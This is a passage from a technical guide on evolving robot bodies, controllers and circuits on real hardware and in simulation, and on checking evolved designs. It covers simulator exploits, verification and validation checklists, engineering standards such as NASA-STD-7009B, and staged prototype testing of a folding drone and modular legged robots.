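An engineer can avoid using a simulator by building every candidate or running it on real hardware, but this is slow. Jakobi cites an experiment in which a Khepera robot took 65 hours to evolve to avoid collisions, at 39 minutes per generation. Someone also has to keep the robot powered and return it to the start after each trial.

Electronic circuits are much easier to test this way, because a computer can rewire some chips almost instantly. In *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics*, Thompson evolved a circuit on such a chip to distinguish a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone. The genotype's 1,800 bits set the functions and connections of 100 cells in one corner of the chip. Many people thought the task was impossible. The circuit had no clock, and each cell responded in a few billionths of a second, far too quickly to time a tone by itself.

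In each generation, Thompson's program loaded 50 candidate circuits onto the chip one at a time, played ten half-second tones to each and measured its output. The 5,000 generations took two to three weeks. The final circuit appeared to work perfectly and used only 32 of the 100 cells.

Some of those 32 cells had no connection through which they could affect the output. Yet when Thompson fixed their values, the circuit worked less well, and in one case much less well. They were probably influencing their neighbours through the power supply or electromagnetic fields. Engineers normally design chips so that such effects don't matter, and a simulator of ideal logic gates would leave them out.

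The circuit had also come to depend on temperature and on its position on the chip. It worked perfectly across the 10 °C range in which it had evolved, centred on about 31 °C. When Thompson warmed the chip to 43 °C with a light bulb or cooled it to 23.5 °C by opening the laboratory windows, the output was no longer steady for one of the tones. Moving the circuit to another part of the same chip reduced its score by about 7%. Another member of the final population was almost perfect in the new position, and 100 more generations restored full performance. Thompson suspected that the circuit would also have problems on a different chip, because no two chips are exactly alike, but he did not test this in the experiment.

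*The Evolved Radio and its Implications*, by Bird and Layzell, describes evolved circuits that depended on their particular components and on nearby equipment. Layzell used ten real transistors to evolve oscillators, circuits that produce a regular signal, with a target of 25 kHz. Half of the 20 runs succeeded, but replacing the transistors with nominally identical ones changed the frequency by as much as 30%. Some oscillators stopped when somebody unplugged a soldering iron on a nearby bench. In earlier experiments, circuits had stopped working when Layzell disconnected the oscilloscope used to measure them, because it had been their path to ground.

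Other circuits scored well without oscillating steadily. They used the tracks on the circuit board as an aerial to pick up radio signals from nearby computers, and amplified them. This earned a high score because Layzell had rewarded strong output even if it was only noise. Without that reward, the search could not get started.

All these experiments used real hardware, so there was no reality gap in the usual sense. But the program measured each circuit on particular parts, at particular temperatures and near particular equipment. A design can come to depend on anything that stays constant during the search, such as a friction value in a simulator or a computer on the next desk. This dependence can be harder to notice with real hardware, because an engineer can list every quantity in a simulator but not everything in a room.

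Varying the conditions helps here too. Thompson planned to test each candidate on about ten chips from different batches, at different temperatures and supply voltages, and score how well it worked on all of them. This amounts to domain randomization with real objects. The chips could run at the same time, so the search would take no longer, but doing the same with ten robots would require ten times as much building and repair.

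#### A robot that builds robots

In *Morphological Evolution of Physical Robots through Model-Free Phenotype Development*, Brodbeck, Hauser and Iida evolved robot bodies on real hardware. A robot arm, the "mother" robot, glued motorized plastic cubes and plain wooden ones together into small walking robots. Each robot's genotype listed the steps for building it, one per cube, and could also set how each motor moved. The arm carried each finished robot to a test area, where an overhead camera measured its speed. A person then took the robot apart and cleaned off the glue.

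The team ran five experiments, each with ten generations of ten robots. About 96% of construction attempts succeeded, and a robot that the arm failed to build scored zero. In every experiment, the speed of the better robots rose by more than 40%. On soft foam, for example, the average speed of the best three rose from 2.8 to 6.7 cm/s.

The scores were noisy, and in some generations the best speed fell even though the program always kept the best designs. In one experiment, the team tested each robot five times and used the middle result. In another, they built every design three times with the motors in different positions, so that a design could not win just because one motor was unusually strong. That protects against a real-world version of Thompson's problem, but triples the building work.

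The arm also limited which bodies could evolve. It could not lift more than 550 g, and each robot had to balance at every stage of construction. Two of the experiments ended with very simple robots that moved at only 2.9 cm/s. When a person held unstable robots during assembly, the bodies became more varied and the best reached 7.2 cm/s. But that experiment also started with good designs from earlier experiments, which could also explain the higher speed.

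Each experiment used a single surface (hard board, carpet or foam). The team later studied four of the best robots more closely, testing each on the surface where it had evolved. The results therefore provide little evidence of how a robot evolved on foam would move on gravel.

### When the body changes too

Most of these methods were easiest to use when the body stayed the same. In the quadruped study, testing another gait meant sending two new numbers to the robot, while testing another body would have meant building it. Yin, Li and colleagues (2026) say in *RAPID* that this expense is why research on designing bodies and controllers together still takes place almost entirely in simulation. They also say that the reality gap often does not grow or shrink steadily as the body changes, so an engineer can't assume that a simulator will accurately predict a design just because it accurately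 predicted the designs on either side of it.

Standard parts make the problem more manageable because an engineer can measure one motor or joint and use those measurements in every body that contains it. Nehme and colleagues did this in 2026 when they corrected their simulator with bench tests. Some effects appear only in the assembled machine, such as a frame bending under its own weight, so the engineer also needs to test some complete robots.

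Standard parts could also make the transferability approach practical for bodies. Nehme and colleagues needed about 1.8 hours per robot, including testing and repairs, so ten real tests would take about 18 hours. The program would need to describe each body as well as its movement. Span alone, for instance, would have identified the flapping wings that the simulator overrated most. Spreading the tests over the whole search would also make sense, because tests of early bodies may not predict well how later ones perform.

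One precaution that requires no new hardware during the search is to stay close to machines that already work. Bohlinger and Peters did this in 2026 by penalizing designs that differed too much from a known robot, but this approach also excludes unusual designs that would have worked. The xenobot team instead used what it learned from built machines to add constraints to later searches.

Yin and colleagues made a robot gripper whose fingers, fingertips and cameras lock into standard slots without tools, and whose software detects which sensors are connected. They estimate that changing the setup takes about 5 seconds instead of 8 minutes. They did not use it for evolution, but at that rate a search that tested 300 grippers would save about 40 hours. The saving applies only to parts that already exist. If every candidate needs a newly printed finger, printing will take far longer than the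 swap.

Brodbeck and colleagues suggest using simulation to choose promising candidates and building only those. This avoids spending hours on robots that have no chance of moving, but a good design that scores lower than it should in simulation, as the best of Rosser's flapping wings did, may never get built. An engineer can reduce that risk by reserving a few builds for designs with lower scores and unusual bodies.

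## Checking the winning design before anything is built

When a search ends, the team has good reasons to distrust the winning design and its high score. A few days of checking can settle many of these doubts, whereas a prototype may take weeks to build. If the prototype fails, it often doesn't show what was wrong with the simulation.

Engineers divide most of this work into verification and validation. Verification tests whether the simulator solves its own equations correctly, which needs no real-world data. Validation compares the simulator's predictions with measurements of real things. In a handbook on simulation, NASA (2026) recommends finishing verification first. A team that compares an unverified simulator with measurements may mistake a coding error for an error in the physics. It may also conclude that the simulator is valid because two errors, such as too long a time step and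 too little friction, cancel out.

### The checklist

The table lists the checks in order, with those that need only a computer near the top. The numerical limits are suggestions for a small walking robot and don't come from any standard.

| Check | Pass criterion |
|---|---|
| 1. Finer time step and mesh | At the last halving, the score changes by less than 5% and the best designs stay in the same order |
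| 2. A second, independently written simulator | The design moves in the same way, meets the requirement and still beats the best conventional design |
| 3. Energy and momentum audit | Unexplained energy is under 2% of the work done by the motors, and changes in momentum match the outside forces |
| 4. Manufacturing tolerances | At least 95 of 100 simulated copies with realistic errors meet every requirement |
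| 5. Reserved trials | The design meets the requirement, at the first attempt, in trials that played no part in the search |
| 6. Validated range | Every important quantity lies where measurements have confirmed the simulator, or the results carry a warning |
| 7. Manufacture | Someone outside the design team can list every part and assembly step, and the finished drawing passes checks 1 to 4 again |
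| 8. Hazard analysis | Every hazard that could cause serious injury has a safeguard that works even if the evolved controller fails |

A team should set its own limits and write them down before it sees any results. NASA warns that criteria chosen later are open to bias, especially when money is short. It is also worth running the first three checks on the best 20 designs instead of the winner alone, because their ranking may change.

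### Finer time steps and meshes

Shorter time steps usually give a more accurate answer. If a design's speed depends strongly on the length of the step, some of that speed comes from errors in the calculation. These invented figures give the speeds the team measured for two walking robots at three time steps.

| Time step (ms) | Design A (m/s) | Design B (m/s) | Faster design |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.00 | 0.42 | A |
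| 2 | 0.55 | 0.41 | A |
| 1 | 0.31 | 0.41 | B |

A search with a 4 ms time step would have chosen A, which looked more than twice as fast as B. With a 1 ms step, B is about a third faster than A. The last halving of the step changed A's speed by 44%, so A fails the 5% limit, while B passes.

The figures also allow a rough estimate of A's true simulated speed. It dropped by 0.45 m/s at the first halving and 0.24 at the second, so each drop is about 0.53 times the one before. If that pattern continues, the remaining drops add up to

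0.24 × 0.53 / (1 − 0.53) ≈ 0.27

That leaves A with a speed of about 0.04 m/s. Three runs are too few to make this forecast reliable, but the team can test it with a run at a 0.5 ms step, which should give about 0.18 m/s if the pattern holds.

This check takes little computing because it covers only a few designs. If a trial takes ten seconds at the original time step, running 20 designs at all three time steps takes about 23 minutes. Refining a three-dimensional mesh takes more computing, because each halving of the cell size multiplies the number of cells by eight and often also requires a shorter time step.

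Some simulators update the controller once per time step, so halving the step also makes the controller react twice as often. The team has to fix the controller's update rate separately, or it will be comparing two different machines. A walking robot's path can also be chaotic, so that a tiny change in one footfall leads to a different route ten seconds later. The exact path may then keep changing however short the step becomes, so the team should compare average speeds over many slightly different starts.

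If the step that gives a settled answer is too slow for everyday use, NASA accepts a longer step, provided the team measures the remaining error and includes it in the uncertainty of the results. The handbook also cautions that a settled answer may still be inaccurate. For example, Design B's result would settle just as well if the simulator's floor had twice the friction of the real one.

### A second simulator

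Refining the time step won't reveal a wrong friction value or a missing physical effect, but testing the design in a simulator written by other people may. Two programs built on the same physics engine are not independent, even if they look different on screen. Ideally, the second simulator uses a different method for modeling contact, which is where robot simulators differ most. Someone should also re-enter the design from its dimensions, because converting the first simulator's files would copy any mistakes in them.

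The winner's score will probably fall in the second simulator, by half in the earlier example of 1,000 designs, so requiring the two scores to match would reject good designs. A more useful test is whether the design still does the job and still beats a conventional design tested in the same simulator.

If the simulators predict different movements for the machine, the team can't tell from this alone which is right, but it can look for the first moment at which the two simulations differ. If that happens when a foot lands, for example, a bench test of that foot on the real floor material may settle the question. Agreement between simulators is weaker evidence than it looks, because most robot simulators share some simplifications. If both programs treat limbs as rigid, neither will show that a real leg would bend.

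### Energy and momentum

An audit of energy can expose a simulator exploit without a second simulator or any measurements. The program adds up the work the motors do during a trial and compares it with where the energy went:

work by motors = gain in motion and height energy + gain in spring energy + losses to friction and damping

Suppose the motors do 12 J of work during a trial. The robot loses 19 J to friction and damping but ends with 2 J more energy than it started with. The losses and the gain total 21 J, but the motors supplied only 12 J, so the simulator created the other 9 J. The audit should also cover short intervals, because energy that appears at one footfall and vanishes at the next would cancel out in the total.

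A simpler version is to switch off the motors and give the robot a push. Its total energy may fall but must never rise.

To check momentum, the program adds up the outside forces over time. A 2 kg robot that speeds up from rest to 1 m/s gains 2 kg m/s of momentum, so the horizontal force from the floor, multiplied by the time it acts, must also equal 2 kg m/s. If the recorded forces provide only 1.2, something other than the floor pushed the robot. While a jumping robot is in the air, only gravity and drag can change the path of its centre of mass, whatever its limbs do. For an antenna, the equivalent check is that the power radiated plus the power lost as heat equals the power fed in.

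These audits would have caught Sims's twitching swimmers and Cheney's vibrating soft robots, but they can't catch errors that don't violate the conservation laws. Simulating too much friction under a foot, for instance, creates no energy but lets the robot push harder than it could in reality.

### Copies with manufacturing errors

A built machine never exactly matches its drawing, so the program makes simulated copies whose lengths, masses and motor strengths differ by as much as the suppliers' tolerances allow, then tests each copy against every requirement. Thibault and colleagues did this with 20 copies of each lens.

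The number of copies limits what the team can conclude. If all 20 copies pass, the true failure rate could still be as high as 14%, at the usual 95% confidence. That limit falls to 3% if all 100 pass, and to 1% if all 300 pass. These limits apply only to the errors that the program simulates.

A search with domain randomization has already tested some variation, but usually over broad ranges guessed before anyone chose the parts. The final check can use the tolerances of the actual motor and printer. Aljalbout and colleagues list wear and temperature among the effects that simulators usually leave out. Both can change stiffness, so a few of the simulated copies should represent the machine after months of use.

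Changing one quantity at a time also helps. If a 1% error in one leg's length halves the speed while similar errors in the other dimensions hardly matter, the builders know which part to measure carefully. The designer can then decide whether such a sensitive machine is worth building.

### Trials held in reserve

A design may depend on the floors, loads and starting positions used in the search, so the team needs to test it in some trials that the search did not use. For a walking robot, these might include a gentler slope, a heavier load and a floor with bumps in new places. The trials should represent the job the machine has to do.

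The reserved trials are most informative the first time they are used. A team whose design fails may keep rerunning the search and testing each new winner on the same trials. If every search produces a bad design, and the trials wrongly pass one bad design in ten, the chance that at least one has passed after *n* attempts is 1 − 0.9ⁿ, which is 41% after five attempts and 65% after ten. The team has then used the reserved trials to select a design, even though the search program never used them.

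Adding the trials to the fitness function makes them lose their value as an independent check sooner. The search then favours any design that passes them, including designs that exploit what the trials fail to test, so a pass shows only that the search worked as specified.

A practical arrangement is to divide the trials into three groups:

- **Search trials**, which the program uses to score every candidate.
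- **Development trials**, which the team may use repeatedly to find and fix faults, knowing that they lose value each time.
- **Final trials**, which someone outside the search team keeps and runs once, on a design that the team has declared finished.

If the design fails the final trials and the team studies why, those trials then belong in the development group, and the person who keeps the reserve has to prepare new ones. A log of every use of the reserved trials lets a reviewer see how many attempts it took to pass.

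The same precaution applies to the measurements used to tune a simulator, as NASA also advises. It matters most for neural networks used in place of a simulator, because they can fit the tuning data closely and still be badly wrong elsewhere.

Some checks belong inside the search. Rejecting any candidate that creates energy saves computing time and stops the population from filling with designs that exploit simulator errors. The energy audit then becomes a requirement that every finalist will pass, so the team should rely on the second simulator and the final trials for independent evidence.

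### Is the simulator valid for this design?

A simulator's domain of validation is the region in which its predictions agree with measurements. To check whether a design lies inside it, the team lists the quantities that affect the physics most, such as span, foot speed and motor load, and compares the winning design with measured machines on each one. Comparing spans would have given a clear warning about Rosser's flapping wings.

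Checking each quantity separately can miss an untested combination. Suppose a team has tested its simulator on light, fast robots and on heavy, slow ones. A heavy, fast robot is within the tested range for both weight and speed, but the team has not tested anything like it.

Evolved designs often fall outside the simulator's validated range because the search was free to leave it. The simulator may still be right about them. NASA's *Standard for Models and Simulations* (2024) permits using a simulator outside its range if the results carry a warning that states which limit was exceeded, by how much, and the likely consequences. A team can also extend the range with a bench test of one joint or foot, or treat its first prototype as a test of both the simulator and the design.

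NASA gives its highest validation rating to a model that predicts power from the International Space Station's solar arrays. The model simplified the station's shape, but engineers compared it with video and electrical readings from the station in orbit, a comparison that isn't possible for a machine that hasn't been built.

### Can anyone make it?

A robot simulator needs a design's shapes, masses and motors, but building the robot requires more detail. Liu and colleagues note that standard robot-learning simulators do not fully represent manufacturing constraints, or the mechanical and electronic details of a finished robot, such as cable routing and cooling.

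The best judge of the winning design is a builder who had no part in it. The builder works out how to make each part and whether a hand or tool can reach every screw. A part's wall may be too thin to print, or a battery may fit only if the robot is assembled around it.

The drawing usually changes during this process. If screws, cables and brackets add 80 g to a 400 g robot, it becomes 20% heavier, and the earlier results no longer apply to the machine the workshop will build. The team therefore has to repeat the computer checks on the finished drawing.

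### Hazards that nobody scored

A hazard analysis is a search for harm that the fitness function did not account for. A robot selected for distance may kick backward at every step, because the score does not penalize hard kicks. Aljalbout and colleagues warn that a controller that relies on errors in the simulator can endanger the robot, its surroundings and people nearby. An evolved body also lacks the safety evidence that, as Liu and colleagues point out, has accumulated over time for robots with a fixed, standard body.

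The analysis can start from the simulation records, which contain each part's maximum speed, force and stored energy. Suppose a robot's 200 g foot reaches 6 m/s at ankle height, where it has 3.6 J of kinetic energy, and its leg springs still hold 20 J after someone switches it off. These figures matter to anyone who picks the robot up, even though they didn't affect its score.

The team then repeats the simulation with things going wrong:

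- One motor jams, or turns at full power in the wrong direction.
- The control signal freezes or arrives late.
- The battery runs down in the middle of a step.
- The robot lands on its back or gets caught on something.
- A person lifts it while it is still moving.

The simulator may be inaccurate in unusual situations, so a harmless simulated result is weak evidence that the machine is safe. People should be protected by safeguards that work without the evolved controller, such as a mechanical stop, a fuse or a screen around the test area, rather than by a rule in the controller for slowing down near them.

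### How engineering standards scale the evidence

Running every check to the highest standard would be wasteful for a toy and essential for a heart implant. Several organizations publish methods for deciding how much evidence a simulation needs. The current editions, as far as catalogues and the publishers' own pages show, are:

- **NASA-STD-7009B**, which NASA approved in March 2024 for simulations of every kind. The handbook that explains it dates from February 2026.
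- **ASME V&V 40-2018**, for medical devices. The American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) has not replaced ASME's *Assessing Credibility of Computational Modeling through Verification and Validation* (2018), but ASME (2026) has added a worked example about part of an artificial knee.
- **ASME V&V 10-2019**, for solid structures. This is ASME's *Standard for Verification and Validation in Computational Solid Mechanics* (2019), reaffirmed in 2025.
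- **ASME V&V 20-2009**, for fluid flow and heat transfer, which Accuris, a seller of standards, lists as reaffirmed in 2021.
- **The US Food and Drug Administration's guidance**, FDA's *Assessing the Credibility of Computational Modeling and Simulation in Medical Device Submissions* (2023), which covers models based on physics or other first principles.

NASA developed its standard partly in response to the investigation of the loss of the space shuttle Columbia. An appendix has a matrix that combines the simulation's influence on a decision with the consequence of a wrong decision. For people, a minor consequence means first aid, a moderate one a minor injury, a significant one a severe injury, and a catastrophic one permanent disability or death. In the table below, "full" means the team should follow the whole standard, and "discretion" means managers and a technical authority decide how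 much of it to apply.

| Influence of the simulation | Negligible | Minor | Moderate | Significant | Catastrophic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Controlling | no need | discretion | full | full | full |
| Significant | no need | discretion | discretion | full | full |
| Moderate | no need | discretion | discretion | discretion | full |
| Minor | no need | no need | no need | discretion | discretion |
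| Negligible | no need | no need | no need | no need | discretion |

A simulation's influence is "controlling" when it is the only information available, as with an unusual evolved machine that nobody has built. If a second credible simulator supports the result, the influence drops to "significant", which changes the requirement only where the consequence is moderate. If there is also plenty of test data on similar machines, the influence drops to "moderate", but a decision that could kill someone still needs the full standard.

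The matrix applies to decisions, so the same robot can appear in different columns. If the team builds one prototype behind a screen, the worst likely outcome is two wasted weeks. But a simulator error could injure someone if the team skips the prototype and orders 500 robots for a children's museum.

NASA also grades the evidence from 0 to 4. For validation, level 1 means that the model is sound on paper, and level 2 means that its important predictions match measurements of a similar system. Level 3 requires measurements of the real system in a representative environment, and level 4 requires measurements over its full range of operation. A simulation of a machine that hasn't been built can therefore reach level 2 at most. The standard doesn't set a required level, but the team has to choose one and report any shortfall. NASA also advises against combining the grades for different kinds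 of evidence, so a high grade for the code can't make up for a lack of measurements.

The FDA's approach follows the ASME standard for medical devices and likewise matches the evidence to the risk. In a webinar on the guidance, Pathmanathan (2024) advises starting with a narrow question about the real world, such as whether an implant resists fatigue fracture under the worst expected load. Asking whether the device is safe is too broad. The team then describes the simulation's role in answering the question, assesses the risk and plans what evidence to gather.

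For each kind of evidence, the team sets out levels of rigour and picks one to suit the risk. In Pathmanathan's example, a bench test might use one sample, several samples, or enough for a statistical conclusion. Before carrying out its plan, the team explains why the plan should be adequate, preferably to the FDA as well. Afterwards, it judges whether the results were adequate.

The guidance excludes models that rely purely on statistics or machine learning, so it would not cover a neural network like the one Bohlinger and Peters used to predict how well a robot would perform. It would cover the physics simulator they used to test their designs. NASA's handbook does include advice on applying its standard to AI models.

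Meeting one of these standards is good evidence that a simulator is accurate, but a search is unusually likely to find designs that score well because of the simulator's errors. The validation tests should therefore include some high-scoring designs from early in the search.

### Must somebody understand the design?

Some engineers would refuse to build a machine if nobody could explain how it works. Their best argument is that tests cover only the conditions somebody thought of. Thompson's evolved circuit, for example, became unreliable outside the temperature range in which it had evolved. Someone who had understood the circuit might have predicted this. Understanding also helps people repair a machine and judge whether a small change to it is safe.

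Others think adequate testing is enough, even if no one can explain why a design works. Rosser's team never tested its explanation for its best flapping wing, but if it had refused to build the wing for that reason, it would have lost its best result and the chance to study it. Explanations can also mislead, because an expert can invent a plausible story for almost any winning design.

Testing alone becomes impractical as the consequences of failure grow. If 300 independent trials all succeed, the failure rate is probably below 1% under the conditions tested. Showing that it is below one in a million would take about three million successes. For a machine that could kill someone, the team needs another reason to expect it to work outside the trials. An explanation of why the design works can provide one, if people have tried to disprove it and failed.

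A team can't be expected to fully understand a laboratory prototype, but it should be able to explain where the design's score comes from, since a design with no identifiable source of thrust or lift may well be an exploit. The team can test an explanation by predicting the effect of a change before simulating it. For example, if the engineers believe that a robot's tail provides balance, they should predict what happens when they shorten or remove it. If the robot walks just as well without the tail, their explanation was wrong, and they may be able to leave the tail off to save weight.

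### Independent review and the record

The people who ran the search are poor judges of its result because they have spent weeks hoping it would succeed. A reviewer should have had no part in defining the score or choosing the winner. For a small project, one engineer from another team may be enough. A machine that could hurt someone needs separate reviewers who understand the simulator, the manufacturing process and the place where the machine will run.

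NASA's standard does not require a technical review, but the findings of any review must reach the people making the decision. The standard rates an informal review by colleagues at level 1, a formal internal review at level 2 and an independent review at level 3. At level 4, independent reviewers also assess the evidence and reproduce the results. Reproducing the results is especially useful for an evolved design because it shows whether the winning score depended on an unrecorded setting or one lucky run.

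The reviewer needs a record that contains:

- **The goal**, including the original requirement, the exact fitness function and every later change to either.
- **The code**, with the version of the simulator, its settings, the random seeds and the genotype of the winner.
- **The size of the search**, including abandoned runs.
- **Rejected designs**, with the reason for each rejection.
- **Known exploits**, with what the team did about them and whether the fault is still in the simulator.
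- **The checks**, with the criteria set beforehand, the results, and how often the team used the reserved trials.
- **Unexplained warnings and disagreements**, including the view of anyone who thinks the team should not build the design.

Rejected designs and known exploits belong in the log because the winner may descend from a rejected design and use a milder form of the same exploit. They are the easiest entries to leave out because they seem resolved. If the log shows that earlier robots gained speed by sinking into the floor, the reviewer can measure how far the winner's feet sink. NASA requires a similar log for any simulation that follows its standard, with each defect tracked from discovery until it is resolved.

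## Building prototypes and testing them in stages

A prototype can fail because the builders made it slightly wrong, because the simulator was wrong, or because the surroundings were harder than those in the search. If a team takes a new robot straight to a gravel path and it falls over, nobody can tell which of these caused the fall. Testing in stages changes one thing at a time, so a failure has fewer possible causes. It also puts riskier tests after safer ones.

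| Stage | What the team does | Result that stops the sequence |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Measure the built copy | Weighs it, finds its balance, and tests its joints and motors | The design fails when the simulation uses the measured values |
| 2. Repeat the simulated task | Runs the same task with the same controller on a similar surface | The machine misses the requirement, or meets it by a movement that the simulator did not predict |
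| 3. Compare with a control | Tests a version without the feature that supposedly matters | The control does just as well |
| 4. Leave nominal conditions | Varies load, battery charge, starting angle and so on, one at a time | A dangerous failure, or too many failures within the range the machine has to handle |
| 5. Widen the surroundings | Moves to new surfaces, slopes and weather | A kind of failure that no earlier stage produced |

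Testing may have to stop even when the design is good. A robot that does its job by moving in an unexpected way may still be useful, but the team can't rely on the simulator to predict the later stages until they know why the movement differs from the simulation.

If the team changes the machine after a stop, the team should go back to stage 1, because the earlier results describe a different machine. In *Standard Test Methods For Response Robots*, which covers robots for emergency crews, the US standards institute NIST advises testers to keep a robot's configuration the same for the whole set of tests. Otherwise they could fit heavy tracks for the stairs and remove them for the speed test. NIST also has each robot repeat each individual test until its reliability is clear, and only then combines tests, for instance by having the robot reach for objects while standing on ramps.

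### Measuring a folding drone

In *Task-Driven Closed-Loop Design Optimization of Passively Morphing Quadrotors*, Arza, Girardi and colleagues (2026) show how much a few measurements of the built machine can explain. They designed a four-rotor drone whose two side arms fold when they hit the edges of a narrow opening and spring back out on the other side. The search adjusted 26 numbers, 22 for the airframe and four for the stiffness of the folding joints.

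Only half of the search was evolutionary. Bayesian optimization chose the first 400 designs, and CMA-ES, an evolutionary method, then refined the best of them over another 400. The best of the first 50 designs succeeded in 15% of its simulated flights. Bayesian optimization raised this to 56% and CMA-ES to 79%. The whole search took about 18 hours on a laptop.

The built drone was 20% heavier than the simulated one, so a search that varied the mass by only 10% would not have covered it. Its resistance to rotation also differed by 10% to 18%, depending on the axis, and its motors responded about 14 milliseconds late, a delay that was not included in the simulation.

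The team compared 50 simulated flights through a 20 cm gap with 50 real ones, recording the maximum angular velocity and maximum tilt in the first 0.2 seconds after each crossing. The simulator used in the search underestimated the median maximum angular velocity by 15% and the median maximum tilt by 42%. When the team repeated the simulation with the built drone's mass and inertia and a motor response fitted to its rotor-speed logs, the differences fell to 6% and 4%.

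This suggests that most of the reality gap in these two quantities came from the drone's weight and motors rather than from how the simulator handled the collision. The team corrected everything at once, so the comparison doesn't show which correction mattered most. A stronger test of the corrected simulator would be to predict the drone's behaviour at a new speed or gap width before flying it. The medians are also a poor guide to the rare bad flights that break a drone.

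### Repeating the simulated task

In the simulated task, the drone started from a hover two metres in front of a wall, crossed a gap at 2 m/s and hovered again on the other side. The real drone, which measures 31.3 cm across with its arms out and 14.1 cm when fully folded, did this through an opening 15 cm wide.

During that flight the drone tilted to 94°, which put it briefly on its side. It would have failed in the search, which counted any attitude error above 30° near the gap as a crash. But 2.2 seconds after crossing, it had recovered to within 10° of level. The strict rule helped the search favour gentle crossings, while a user mainly needs the drone to still be flying afterwards. Before the first flight, the team should choose the standard the prototype must meet, as with the computer checks.

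Arza and colleagues also adjusted the controller for the real flights, raising the minimum rotor speed from 83 to 200 revolutions per second and penalizing sudden changes in motor commands more heavily. Such adjustments are normal, but the team should then repeat the simulation with the new settings. Otherwise, it will be comparing simulated and real flights that used different controllers.

The drone can pass through a 15 cm gap, the narrowest tested, but the paper gives no success rate for that width. The repeated flights used a 20 cm gap.

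### Comparing with a control

A prototype can work for reasons unrelated to its evolved features. Comparing it with a control can help show whether a feature matters. A control is a second machine, or a second version of the same one, that differs only in the feature under test.

Arza and colleagues tested whether folding arms made the drone worse at ordinary flying. They built a "rigid twin" with the same shape and weight but no folding joints, and each version made three flights in circles, using the same three battery packs. The average position error was 1.7 cm with folding arms and 1.5 cm with rigid ones, and the folding version used less than 1% more power. The weights had to match because a lighter twin would have used less power anyway.

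The team also tested whether the search had to optimize shape and joints together, which this control doesn't show. They ran separate searches that could change only the shape or only the joints. In simulation, both kinds of search produced designs that failed at the narrower gaps, but nobody built those designs.

The right control depends on the claim being tested. The team that built machines from frog cells turned the bodies upside down to see whether their shape mattered. A good conventional machine is the best comparison for judging whether the evolutionary search was worth the effort.

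### Finding where the prototype fails

The search had included only straight approaches to the gap. Arza and colleagues then rotated the flight path in steps and, at each angle, flew the drone 20 times through the 20 cm opening.

| Approach angle | Failures in 20 flights |
|---|---|
| 0°, 10° and 20° | none at any angle |
| 30° | 1 arm dislocated |
| 35° | 3 arms dislocated, 1 excessive loss of height |

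At 40°, the drone did not get through in several attempts.

At an angle α, the folded drone takes up 14.1/cos α centimetres of the opening. This reaches 20 cm at about 45°, which is the largest angle its folded width allows. The real limit was between 35° and 40°, fairly close to that maximum.

The team blames the dislocated arms on 3D printing and other limits of a prototype. That is plausible, but an angled approach also pushes the arm in directions the joint was not designed to bend, so a better-made joint might not fully solve the problem.

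Increasing the angle gradually also revealed a warning sign before flights began to fail. The median peak rotation rate rose from 10.5 radians per second on a straight approach to 16.0 at 20°, where all the flights still succeeded, and then to 22.7 at 35°. A team that recorded only successes and failures would have seen no change until 30°.

The machine's intended job should determine how far these tests go. The US aviation regulator based durability and reliability testing of the Wingcopter 198 drone on the limits of its intended operating environment (FAA, 2022). The team should test up to the limits it intends to state, but the machine needn't survive conditions it will never encounter.

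### Legged robots outdoors

Northwestern's modular robots moved through surroundings much less like those in their simulations. Yu and colleagues call them legged metamachines because each consists of smaller machines that can move on their own. Each module has two 24 cm links joined by a sphere that holds a single motor, a battery and a circuit board. The module can roll at 0.46 m/s, turn on the spot and jump 37 cm.

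The manuscript of the 2026 journal article confirms that the team used Bayesian optimization over a learned code of eight numbers. Reuters' *AI-designed 'metamachines' keep moving after damage* (2026) instead repeats Northwestern University's account that the machines were evolved. The tests are still useful here because these bodies, like evolved ones, came from a search that relied on a simulator.

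The program trained every controller on a flat simulated floor, with domain randomization. For the assembled robots, it first varied the friction coefficient between 0.8 and 1.2 and the mass by 10% either way. Later it varied friction between 0.4 and 0.8 and mass by 20%. The team says the walking controllers are small enough to run on a module's own chip, but in the tests a remote computer sent the robots their commands by WiFi. The simulator imitated the delay by repeating the previous command half the time.

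The team built three designs from the search, with three, four and five modules, and a human-designed five-module quadruped. The team did not choose the three search designs on scores alone, although the university calls them the best. The team trained candidates in further skills before selecting any, and the three-module robot came from searches with extra rules that favoured tall, symmetrical bodies.

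On a flat indoor surface, the three designs ranked in the same order by speed as in simulation. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because a random ordering of three robots would match the prediction one time in six.

Outdoors, the robots walked over uneven brick, grass, leaves, gravel, sand, mud and tree roots without further training. They could also jump and turn themselves upright. There were failures too:

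- A single module could roll on concrete and brick but not on grass.
- On loose gravel and sand, the three-module robot tended to dig with its "tail" before it picked up enough speed.
- On leaves and other slippery, uneven ground, the same robot sometimes flipped over and had to right itself.

#### What the outdoor runs show

These runs are good evidence that the bodies and controllers do not depend on the exact floor in the simulator. Nobody had simulated gravel or mud, so the search could not have exploited errors in simulating them.

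They are much weaker evidence that the simulator was accurate, because a robot that runs at a third of its predicted speed can still appear to move well on video. Yu and colleagues compare simulated and real speeds only by rank, and only on the flat surface.

The outdoor runs also don't show that the search produced better robots than people could. The hand-designed quadruped coped with the outdoor terrain too, although in simulation it scored lower than designs found in each of the 12 search runs that the team compared. A fairer comparison would send each robot over the same measured course the same number of times, and report speeds and falls beside the simulated figures.

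#### Tests with severed legs

The damage tests had a better experimental control, though they used the hand-designed quadruped. Yu and colleagues trained separate controllers for the intact body, for bodies missing one leg or both hind legs, and for a single remaining module. They then trained one controller to imitate all of these, without giving it data on which parts were missing.

On the physical robot, the researchers removed one hind leg, then both, then everything but one module, and compared the new controller with the original on each damaged body. The new controller moved the robot farther forward in every case. The two performed about equally well on the intact robot, so preparing the controller for damage did not clearly worsen its performance there.

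The team had trained the controller for these three kinds of loss, and only the exact locations of the cuts to the modules were new. The physical tests therefore show that the controller tolerates variations on damage it was trained on. Evidence about other kinds of damage, such as dead motors, comes from simulation.

A lost leg can roll home, as the university also writes, but it can "rejoin its team" only if someone attaches it with six screws and nuts, because the robots can't reassemble themselves.

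### How many trials are enough

Ten successes in a row look convincing, but a machine that fails one time in five has an 11% chance of producing them. If a machine fails in a fraction *p* of trials, the chance that *n* independent trials all succeed is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of *p* at which this chance drops to 5%:

upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

If no trial fails, the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate is about 26% after 10 trials, 5% after 59 and 1% after 299. *CORE-RL* (2026) applies the same calculation to learned controllers at 90% confidence, which reduces the number of trials needed for the 5% bound from 59 to about 45.

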